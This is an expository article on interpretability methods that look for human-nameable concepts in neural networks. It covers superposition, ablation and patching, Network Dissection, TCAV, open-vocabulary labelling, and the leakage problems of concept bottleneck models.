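# Interpretability methods that assume neural networks use human-nameable concepts

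## What counts as a concept that a human could name

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers often look for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that goes with something people have a word for, such as "wheel" in an image classifier, "king safety" in a chess program, or "deception" in a chatbot, and use that word as part of the explanation. This only works if the network's computation divides up roughly the way human vocabulary does. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its outputs accurate, and does not explicitly reward intermediate steps that a person could name.

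Many researchers expect networks to develop concepts that people use. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reconstructs their reasoning: people use concepts such as objects and grammatical rules to classify pictures or write text, and networks now do the same tasks, so networks must have developed the same concepts. This inference is weak. A classifier that separates sweaters from shoes could use overall shape or shoelaces, but it could also use a texture typical of knitwear that people never pay attention to, or whatever background happened to appear with sweaters in the training photos.

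### Activations, units and directions

InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photos, is a good example because researchers have spent thousands of hours studying its internals. Suppose its input is a photo of a car. The pixel values pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from earlier ones by taking weighted sums and applying a simple nonlinear function (here ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). A layer's *activation* is the list it computes for one input. Each entry in the list is a *unit*, meaning a neuron or, in image networks, a channel that applies the same detector at every position in the picture.

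Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cars. They found from its weights that its activation rises when wheel detectors fire near the bottom of the image patch it covers and window detectors fire near the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mostly respond to dogs, rather than concentrating it in a purer car detector.

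Researchers need directions as well as units to describe this second arrangement. An activation with *d* entries is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and each unit is one axis of that space. A *direction* is any vector *v* in the space and can combine many units. The *projection* of an activation *a* on it, (*a* · *v*)/‖*v*‖, measures how strongly the direction is present for this input. In the later layer, "car" is a direction that combines the dog units. A *feature* is a candidate element of the network's own representation, usually a direction that researchers found without using labels.

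According to the Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that individual neurons in vision networks seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Olah and colleagues are more optimistic, and hold that the typical unit (or some other direction) makes sense once someone studies it properly. But they also report a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no shared property.

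*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a small model to show why training can mix features together. Its artificial inputs *x* are made of several features, each a number that may be zero most of the time. The model compresses them into fewer dimensions with *h* = *Wx* and reconstructs the input as *x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*). Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is. With five features, two dimensions and features that are always active, the model stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. As the features become rarer, it stores more of them, no longer all at right angles, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions. Two overlapping features interfere only when both are active, which is rare, and the ReLU step with a negative *b* removes much of the remaining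 noise.

In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This is consistent with the car signal in the dog units, since a network can keep the two apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. A photo of a dog in a car should be a hard case. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their toy-model results apply to real networks.

### Changing an activation to see what depends on it

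Reading activations gives only correlations. To test whether the rest of the network depends on a unit or direction, researchers deliberately change its activation (an *intervention*) and see whether the output changes.

In *ablation*, researchers remove the car unit by setting it to zero, or subtract the car direction from the activation, and check whether the network's score for "car" falls. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a direction. If adding the car direction to the activation for a photo of an empty street raises the car score, later layers respond to that direction as they would to a car.

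*Patching* takes three runs of the network. A researcher first runs it on the intact photo and stores every activation, then runs it on a copy with the wheels blurred out, which lowers the car score. In the third run, the researcher uses the blurred copy again but replaces one layer's activation with the stored one. If the score recovers, that activation carries information that the blur removed. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, explains the same procedure for language models in a Stanford lecture, *Model Interpretability & Editing* (2023). In that version, the input is a sentence that places the Space Needle in Seattle, and the researcher adds noise to the words "Space Needle" and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" patching restores.

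Even if restoring a layer by patching restores a fact, that layer may not be a good place to edit the fact. Kim's slides for the lecture *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines* (2023) report near-zero correlation between patching results and editing success in the language model GPT-J. Some layers were better to edit than others regardless of the patching results, and the choice of layer explained 94% of the variance in editing success.

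### Three working definitions of a concept

Freiesleben describes what concepts do without settling what they are. Concepts sort objects, so "wheel" applies to some objects and not to others. One can define the category either by pointing to all its members or by listing the properties that a member must have. A concept is also an ability. A child has learned addition if she can correctly do moderately difficult sums she has never seen before. She can also learn it only partly, for example if she can add positive numbers but not negative ones.

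*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge". "Knowledge" means information that helps to solve a task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. The paper's test is whether the knowledge transfers to someone who can then use it on a task. For example, a person who learns what a beak is can use that to identify birds. By the same standard, "wheel" is a concept if learning it makes someone better at telling cars from boats.

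Engineering papers usually define concepts more narrowly. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) treats concepts as yes-or-no attributes such as "Red Fruit", so each image comes with a string of zeros and ones. According to the survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), its field most commonly defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, either an entry in the lexical database WordNet, such as "ear", or a combination, such as "fluffy ear".

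That last definition requires a concept to be describable in language, so it rules out by wording alone that a network could have a concept people lack the language for, a question that should stay open. Schut and colleagues' definition does not require a human, and in their own work the first learner is another AI system. For Freiesleben, a network may learn all sorts of concepts, and one of them is a *human* concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time. Nobody had the concept "smartphone" a century ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had many hunting concepts that nobody now understands.

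### Four levels of nameability

"Can a human name it?" hides several different situations. At least four levels are worth keeping apart:

1. A word exists. "Wheel", "window" and "car" are on this level.
2. No word exists, but a short description in existing words does. Some early units in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth, blurry content on the other, which seems to help in finding the edge of an object, such as a car in front of an out-of-focus street. Olah and colleagues found these units confusing at first and now call them high-low frequency detectors.
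3. No description is at hand, but a person could learn the concept from examples. Imagine a unit that is active for some photos of cars and not for others. Nobody can say what the photos have in common, yet someone who has looked through fifty sorted ones sorts the next fifty correctly. The nearest real case is in chess, where Schut and colleagues used example positions to teach four grandmasters ideas from the program AlphaZero.
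4. No person could learn it, from any examples or with any amount of help.

A concept is *human-nameable* if it sits on one of the first two levels. The difference between those levels still matters in practice. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) ask the reader to imagine having no word "house" and describing a house afresh each time. That would be slow and would also rule out "houseboat" and "courthouse", because people build new expressions from words far more easily than from paragraphs.

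A concept's level depends partly on who is trying to name or learn it. Dutch speakers have a word, *gezelligheid*, for (roughly) a sense of warmth and coziness in company, while English speakers have to describe it. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players partly because a champion may be able to learn an idea that is far too hard for a beginner. The fourth level is therefore hard to establish, because a lesson that failed might have worked with other pupils or other examples. The usual candidates are adversarial examples, such as a photo of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after researchers add noise too faint for people to see. Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will not be able to reason over such cases. Freiesleben treats it as an open question whether humans could in principle understand the patterns behind them.

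### The two circles

In a 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kim drew the relation between human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. One circle, *H*, holds what people have representations for, and the other, *M*, holds what machines have representations for. People and machines share the concepts in the overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, while those in *H* − *M* belong only to people and those in *M* − *H* only to machines. A *machine-only concept* is a distinction in *M* − *H* that a network represents and uses but that no human currently has a concept for.

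In her Stanford lecture, Kim illustrates the human side with "this dog is fluffy" and the machine side with move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. A commentator called the move very strange, and it helped AlphaGo win the game. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she put the same move in the machine-only region at the keynote. The move is a vivid illustration but thin evidence of a machine-only concept, because a surprising move shows that AlphaGo played differently from humans but not why. Hewitt and colleagues say only that AlphaGo *may* have had a general concept behind the move, and Schut and colleagues list raw computing power, alongside new knowledge, among the possible sources of superhuman play.

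The boundary between human and machine concepts is also less clear than the circles suggest. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that many concepts that people and networks appear to share would turn out to differ on close inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in an OpenAI language model whose activation tracked positive and negative sentiment reasonably well on a standard test set. They would rather give it its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways nobody has yet mapped. The car unit may also differ from the human concept, since a person still recognizes a car on blocks with its wheels off, while a unit that depends on wheels below windows may not respond to it.

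The circles also don't line up with the four levels, because they show which concepts people have now, while the levels describe what it would take for people to have them. High-low frequency detectors may well have been in *M* − *H* until someone worked them out, even though the words to describe them already existed. Schut and colleagues also count new connections between familiar ideas as part of *M* − *H*. Some machine-only concepts could therefore move into the overlap once someone describes them well.

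### Presence, location and coverage

Schut and colleagues complain that most interpretability research has tried to "shoehorn" *M* into the overlap. A method can do this by making one or more of three assumptions, which are easy to confuse.

*Presence* is the assumption that the network represents the human concept at all. Freiesleben requires that some part of the model is active when the concept applies, and that removing or altering that part changes the network's ability to do what the concept is for. *Location* is the assumption that the network represents things of the relevant kind where the researcher looks, whether in single units, in linear directions or in one chosen layer. *Coverage* is the assumption that human concepts account for everything that matters to the network's behaviour. Each assumption can fail while the other two hold.

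Suppose InceptionV1 classifies cars by wheels and windows alone, each with its own unit in the layer under study, and a researcher looks for "door" there. Location holds because each part has its own unit, and coverage holds because "wheel" and "window" explain the whole decision. Presence fails because "door" belongs to *H* − *M*. This failure may be hard to notice, since doors appear in photos that also contain car windows, and a search that starts from example photos of doors can find the window signal and label it "door". Freiesleben gives an example in which basketballs are the only orange things in a set of images, so the "basketball" direction may really be the direction for orange.

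A network can represent a nameable concept without having a unit dedicated to it. In the layer where the car signal is spread over dog units, a researcher who examines the units one by one will find dog detectors and conclude that the network doesn't represent cars. Searching over directions solves this particular problem, but it relies on the assumption that the network encodes concepts linearly. Schut and colleagues make this assumption and accept that they may miss concepts encoded in other ways.

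Coverage fails if the researcher finds wheels, windows and cars exactly where expected but something else also affects the score. If faint noise is added to the car photo, as in the panda case, the label may change even though every part of the car is still visible. Freiesleben takes adversarial examples as a sign that networks rely on predictive patterns that people do not use, and he speculates that there are more useful concepts of that kind than of the human kind. However, Elhage and colleagues found preliminary signs that superposition may be linked to adversarial examples, in which case some of the fragility would come from interference between ordinary features. Coverage can also fail because researchers leave out a familiar concept. For example, if a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, an explanation will be wrong if "snow" is not on the list of concepts.

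In practice, the failures are hard to tell apart. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues took image classifiers and removed units that seemed to match particular concepts. By Freiesleben's account, accuracy on the affected classes fell by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He takes the small average drop as evidence that those units did not represent the concepts. But the drop would also be small if other units carried the same concepts, or if the network relied on a texture that nobody had thought to name.

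## Matching units and directions to a fixed list of concepts

The most direct way to look for human concepts in a network is to list the concepts first, then check which parts of the network match them. Such a predefined list is a *concept dictionary*. Network Dissection compares individual units with a dictionary of about 1,200 visual concepts. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) starts from one concept, which the user illustrates with photos, and finds a direction for it in the network's activations.

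### Network Dissection

Network Dissection requires images whose pixels people have already labelled with concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five collections of annotated photos into a dataset called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Each concept is an English word with at least ten sample images. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Merging the collections removed positions such as "left" from the labels.

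The method then handles each unit separately:

1. Run the network on every Broden image and record the unit's activation at each position in the picture.
2. Choose a threshold for this unit that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the photo and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, divided by the number that are either.
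5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose the whole collection has 40,000 pixels, and the unit is active above the threshold on 200 of them. Annotators have labelled 300 pixels "car", 100 of which are among the unit's 200. The union is 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. For "wheel", with 60 labelled pixels and 30 shared, it is 30/230, or about 0.13. Both scores pass the cut-off, and the unit gets the label "car" because that score is higher. A score of 0.25 is high in practice. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) single out bus and airplane detectors above 0.25 as especially good.

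The cut-off is lenient for concepts that cover little of the picture and strict for those that cover a lot. If the unit and the "car" label shared only 20 pixels, the IoU would be 20/480, or 0.042, and the unit would still count as a car detector even though nine-tenths of its strongest activations lay outside the car. If "sky" covers 4,000 pixels, a unit whose 200 pixels all lie on sky scores only 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank, so the score is more reliable for comparing networks than for labeling any one unit.

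They also count distinct concepts rather than matched units, so their headline numbers do not give the share of units that match. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network trained to recognize scenes, match 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some concepts, such as "airplane", match several units. A check with human raters on an older network, AlexNet, comes closer to giving that share. Raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, and Network Dissection's label for 71% of those 194, which is a little over half of the layer.

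### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues found evidence against a 2013 report by Szegedy and colleagues that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. They applied a random rotation to the activation of the same AlexNet layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 units, and the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. A rotation loses no information, and the network's outputs stay exactly the same if the next layer first undoes it. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers on the rotated activation and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% for layers retrained without the rotation.

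This is good evidence that training aligns some units with concepts in Broden, even though the network wasn't rewarded for it. It also shows that low scores can be misleading. The rotated network can distinguish everything the original can, but a researcher who dissected only the rotated one would find few human concepts in it.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, are unconvinced that networks learn human concepts by accident, and name Network Dissection among the tools used to support the idea. One of their arguments is that dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, pushes networks to spread information over many units. Bau and colleagues' comparison gives mixed evidence on this point, since AlexNet trained without dropout had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Freiesleben and König also argue, as Freiesleben does elsewhere,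 that removing a supposed concept unit changes little. In one case from the VGG-16 study, however, the four units whose individual removal most hurt accuracy on "ski resort" had matched concepts typical of ski resorts.

### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, do without labelled pixels. The user explains a concept by showing examples, and 30 pictures from an image search were sometimes enough. To measure how much a classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes, the procedure is:

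1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos.
2. Run both sets through the network and record one layer's activation for each photo.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped activations from the random ones. This is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a labelled property from activations, and its boundary is a flat surface in activation space.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to that boundary (its *normal vector*), pointing to the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept direction *v*.
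5. For each zebra photo, compute the *directional derivative* *S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*, where *h*(*a*) is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activation *a*. A positive *S* means that a tiny step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score.
6. The *TCAV score* is the fraction of zebra photos for which *S* is positive.

In a layer with only two entries, the gradient for one photo might be (2, −1) and the concept direction (0.6, 0.8). Then *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the photo counts as positive. If 80 out of 100 zebra photos are positive, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of *S* matters, so a photo with *S* = 0.001 counts as much as one with *S* = 5.

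A linear classifier will produce a direction for any set of photos, including a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random photos, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5 in a t-test. In GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), "dotted" at first had a high score for zebras in one of the middle layers, but the test removed it. In the runs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras. It was compared only with a few other textures, such as dots and zigzags, so the result doesn't show how stripes compare with body shape or savannah grass.

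A second experiment compares TCAV with something close to a known answer. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each one relied on the caption. TCAV scores closely matched this reliance. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

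In that setting, the network had only two obvious things to rely on, and the researchers had added one of them. Elsewhere, a direction can be stable and still have the wrong name. Kim and colleagues trained a direction for "CEO" and used it to sort photos of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits and ties. A high TCAV score for "CEO" could therefore be partly a score for suits. The t-test can't detect this because the suits are in the CEO photos on every run.

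### When the right concept is not on the list

In Network Dissection, some concept on the list always scores highest for a unit, even if the right one is missing. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a unit in a scene classifier that Network Dissection labels "bullring". The unit's IoU of 0.05 is above the cut-off, so it counts as a detector. They found that it responds to sports fields in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields. The best formula they found for another unit was "cradle or autobus or fire escape". They recognized that unit as a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

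When no concept passes the cut-off, the researcher doesn't know whether the unit tracks nothing in particular or tracks something that Broden leaves out. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their rater study illustrates it. In AlexNet's first layer, raters agreed with a human description for 57 of 96 units, but accepted Network Dissection's label for only 37% of those. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden has too few colours and textures to describe most of these units well. They could name the missing concepts only because people had already looked at the units. Broden also could not have had an entry for the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, because every entry is a word and describing these detectors takes a phrase.

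When a search finds few or no detectors for a concept, other knowledge can sometimes show whether they are really absent. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to add colour to black-and-white photos. Its inputs had no colour, so it's reasonable to believe that the detectors are absent.

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that TCAV only shows that a concept is related to a prediction, and the concept that matters most may be one that nobody tested. They describe a *completeness score* to detect this. A researcher measures how strongly each concept direction is present in an input, gives only these numbers to a new model, and trains it to recover the right answer. The score is

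(accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

If the network's accuracy is 90%, chance accuracy is 10%, and accuracy using only the concepts is 50%, completeness is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a network receives *m* random bits and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. Completeness is 1 with all *m* bits as concepts but 0 with *m* − 1 of them, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time, so the others predict it no better than chance.

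A low completeness score shows that the list has a gap but doesn't identify what is missing. A high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the directions and not on their names. Directions that span the whole activation space would give a score of 1 even if their labels were shuffled.

### The same network with two sets of photos

A dictionary consists of words and pictures that illustrate them, and both affect the result. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed the photos while keeping the network and the method fixed. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorts images into 365 kinds of scene, and the photos came from ADE20k and Pascal, two parts of Broden.

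With Network Dissection, 123 units in the last layer before the classifier passed the cut-off on both sets of photos, ADE20k and Pascal. About half of them received very different labels from the two sets (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another was labelled "tent" with one set (score 0.042) and "bus" with the other (score 0.279). Only seven of the 69 scored above the cut-off for both of their labels, which suggests that most of them were not units that respond to two unrelated things.

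For TCAV, they trained directions for the same 32 concepts on each set. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Both directions still recognized the concept well in their own photos, which is possible because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many boundaries that separate the same pictures. But TCAV multiplies the gradient by one particular direction, and two nearly perpendicular directions can easily give derivatives with opposite signs.

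Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is the content of the photos. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom photos tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible. When they explained whole scene classes using concepts, the explanation for "hockey arena" listed grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. They advise using photos similar to those the network was trained on. They also retrained the network's final layer on each set to copy the network's original predictions, using the full activation. The copy agreed with the original on 63.7% of Pascal photos and 75.7% of ADE20k photos. An explanation based on concepts people labelled in those photos is unlikely to agree with the network more often than the copy did.

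Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder to learn than the class they explain. The explanation for "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and a linear classifier recognized each of these less well than the network recognized bathrooms. A network that recognizes bathrooms better than bathtubs probably doesn't use bathtubs to recognize bathrooms. The comparison somewhat favors the scene classes, because the network was trained on them, while the concept classifiers used features from a network trained on other images. They tested each method on only one network, so how much labels shift in other networks is unknown.

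### Longer lists and open vocabularies

If the list of concepts is too short, it can be extended. Mu and Andreas do this by combining concepts already in Broden. They search for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and keep the ten best formulas at each step as they add concepts. With up to ten concepts per formula, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some of that rise was guaranteed, because the search replaces the best single concept only with a formula that scores higher.

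They then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged 88 (69%) to be meaningful combinations and the other 40 (31%) to be responding to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the words in the formula had no obvious connection, as with the vertical rails, so a person still had to supply the idea that united them. The formulas also can't express position, because the search leaves out relations such as "above" and "below". InceptionV1's car unit, which responds to windows above wheels, could at best be described as "window OR wheel OR car".

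A high score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. Mu and Andreas applied the same search to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One unit scored 0.586 with a formula that amounts to "the first sentence contains a noun, and the second doesn't contain *sleeping*, *alone* or *nobody*". Many sentence pairs fit this description, and Mu and Andreas list the unit as unclear. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticizes them for not validating that the formulas reflect what the model does. Mu and Andreas did report one relevant test, in which they pasted words or image patches into inputs to target particular units and changed the network's predictions in the way the formulas suggested.

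*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) splits the IoU into parts for finer analysis but keeps the annotated concepts and the same logical operators, so even the best possible formula is limited by those concepts. *CoSy* (2024) notes that both Network Dissection and the formula search need images with labelled regions and work mainly on convolutional networks.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) removes the need for labelled regions by using CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. CLIP scores how well each probing image fits each word on a list. The researcher records how active the unit is on each image and labels the unit with the word whose pattern of scores is most similar. Because nobody has to annotate the images, the list can be any length. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) does something similar for formulas by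 replacing the human annotations with a segmentation model, which marks the region of an image that fits a text description, even one it never saw in training.

These methods depend much less on Broden, and their lists can include phrases as well as words. An analyst who suspects a high-low frequency detector could enter "sharp detail on one side, blur on the other". But somebody still has to think of that phrase before the method can return it, and thinking of it was the difficult part for Olah and colleagues. The labels now also depend on a second network. If CLIP or the segmentation model cannot reliably pick out vertical rails, a unit that detects them will get some other label, and there will be no annotations to check that label against.

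Long lists of concepts are also hard for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to identify the concepts in photos and use them to predict a classifier's output. People spotted 71.7% of the concepts present when given 8 to look for, and 56.8% when given 32. Most preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts. This limits the length of an explanation, not the size of the dictionary it draws on, but an accurate description that needs hundreds of entries will not help most people.

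### Questions that are about human concepts

Much of this criticism assumes that the goal is to find out what a unit or a network really represents, but users often want to answer a narrower question. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) introduces TCAV with questions such as "Did the 'human' concept matter?" and "Which concept mattered more?" A human list is the right tool for these questions because they already specify the concepts. Despite their doubts about human concepts in networks, Freiesleben and König hold that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, and that auditing a model, debugging it and helping someone contest its decision may each need a different kind.

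Kim and colleagues' medical example shows that the answer to a narrow question can be useful without a complete account of the network. They applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and found that, for the mild grade 1, it was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network also often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight. They also found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", which is worth knowing whatever else a network uses.

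Narrow questions don't need the coverage assumption, but they still rely on the assumptions about presence and location. A positive result for "female" may reflect long hair instead, and a negative one may only mean that the auditor looked in the wrong layer. In the audits where the answer matters most, the auditor usually wants to be able to rely on a negative result.

This defence isn't enough to support broader claims about how human-like a network is. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that start from human labels are especially efficient at sampling the overlap between human and machine concepts, and that what lies outside this overlap remains an open empirical question. The VGG-16 layer's count of 93 matched Broden concepts would be the same whether its remaining units tracked nothing or tracked a hundred distinctions that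 nobody has a word for.

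## Networks built to reason through named concepts

Researchers can train a network to compute human concepts instead of searching for them in a finished network. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and then predicts the answer from that list alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) converts ordinary image classifiers into such models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit disagrees with human annotations. In a bird classifier, a concept predictor *g* turns a photo into values for concepts such as "black wing" and "red beak", and a final predictor *f* turns those values into a species.

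### Training and correcting a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues used two datasets. One has 36,369 knee x-rays, which the model grades for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other has 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- *Independent*: train *g* to predict the annotated concepts, and separately train *f* to predict the answer from the annotated concepts. The parts meet only at test time, when *f* receives *g*'s predictions.
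- *Sequential*: train *g* first, then train *f* on *g*'s predictions.
- *Joint*: train both at once to minimise (error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts), where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

| Training | X-ray grading error (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

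The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays but did reduce it somewhat on birds. These were good results in 2020, because earlier bottleneck models had been less accurate than ordinary networks.

The design also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that the model mistook an artefact for a bone spur, she can change that value and run *f* again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with annotated ones. Correcting two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, independent training did best, which makes sense because its *f* had learned from true values. The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

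In one joint x-ray model, for which Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Its concept units matched the true concepts less well, so *f* had learned to rely on other information in them.

### How a concept score can carry other information

Suppose a bottleneck has a single concept, "has wings", and the task is to tell robins from crows. Both have wings, so the true value is 1 for every photo and can't be used to tell them apart. But most bottleneck models pass on a *soft* score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. If *g* gives robins 0.51 and crows 0.53, both scores count as "yes", and concept accuracy is perfect. The final predictor can learn to label anything above 0.52 a crow and get every photo right. The explanation "crow, because it has wings" would be false, and a person who corrected the score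 to 1 would cause every robin to be labelled a crow. A larger λ pushes the scores towards 1, but 0.991 and 0.993 separate the birds just as well.

Researchers call this *leakage*. Joint training encourages it because leaked information reduces the error on the answer. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured the effect by training x-ray models with only one concept each. For comparison, a predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to the comparison predictor's, and the researchers concluded that independent training may be the only variant that works as intended.

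Soft concept scores can leak information beyond the concepts themselves, even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a sequential model to tell odd from even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Every true concept value was 0, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. They explain that a classifier's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. A 9 that looks a bit like a 4 can therefore score higher on "is a four" than a 0 does, and the final predictor can use the difference. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries also leaked information, and leaked more as their number grew.

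Even if a bottleneck model's score for "increased tremors" predicts Parkinson's disease well, it doesn't follow that tremors do.

Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which pixels affect each concept, and found that "wing pattern" in the bird models depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. They warn that their saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models, but the annotations could plausibly explain the result. Koh and colleagues had used majority voting to give all birds of a species the same attributes, so a network could recognize the species first and infer the wing pattern from that. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) similarly reports that a chest x-ray model used the same parts of the image to predict all concepts when every image of a class had the same concept labels.

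### Repairs

The simplest fix is to pass on *hard* values, 0 or 1, so that 0.51 and 0.53 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the answer. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, while hard values reduced it to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Hard values discard the model's uncertainty, so the paper restores some of it by running the concept predictor repeatedly with random units switched off and averaging the results.

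Whether rounding fully prevents leakage depends on how leakage is defined. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that models with hard values cannot leak by definition, if the concepts are learned separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the data than they expected. Both can be true, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million possible combinations, which can identify an image quite precisely even if the concepts are meaningless. Rounding removes the hidden signal within each concept, but the final predictor may still use the combination to get information that none of the concept names describes.

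Another approach, concept whitening, trains the concept representations to be uncorrelated with each other. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of their concepts from any part of the whitened representation. One reason is that uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, if *x* is symmetric around zero, *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated, although *x* determines *x*². The 2025 paper on leakage measures it as the extra information that the predicted concepts carry about the answer, compared with the true concepts.

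Mahinpei and colleagues suggest testing a concept list by comparing accuracy with soft and hard scores. If soft scores predict the answer much better, the list probably leaves out something the task needs.

### When the list is incomplete

A concept bottleneck that doesn't leak extra information can predict only as well as its list of concepts allows. Margeloiu and colleagues' benchmark predictor had an error of 0.16 when given the true values of all ten x-ray concepts, but at least 0.59 when given any one alone.

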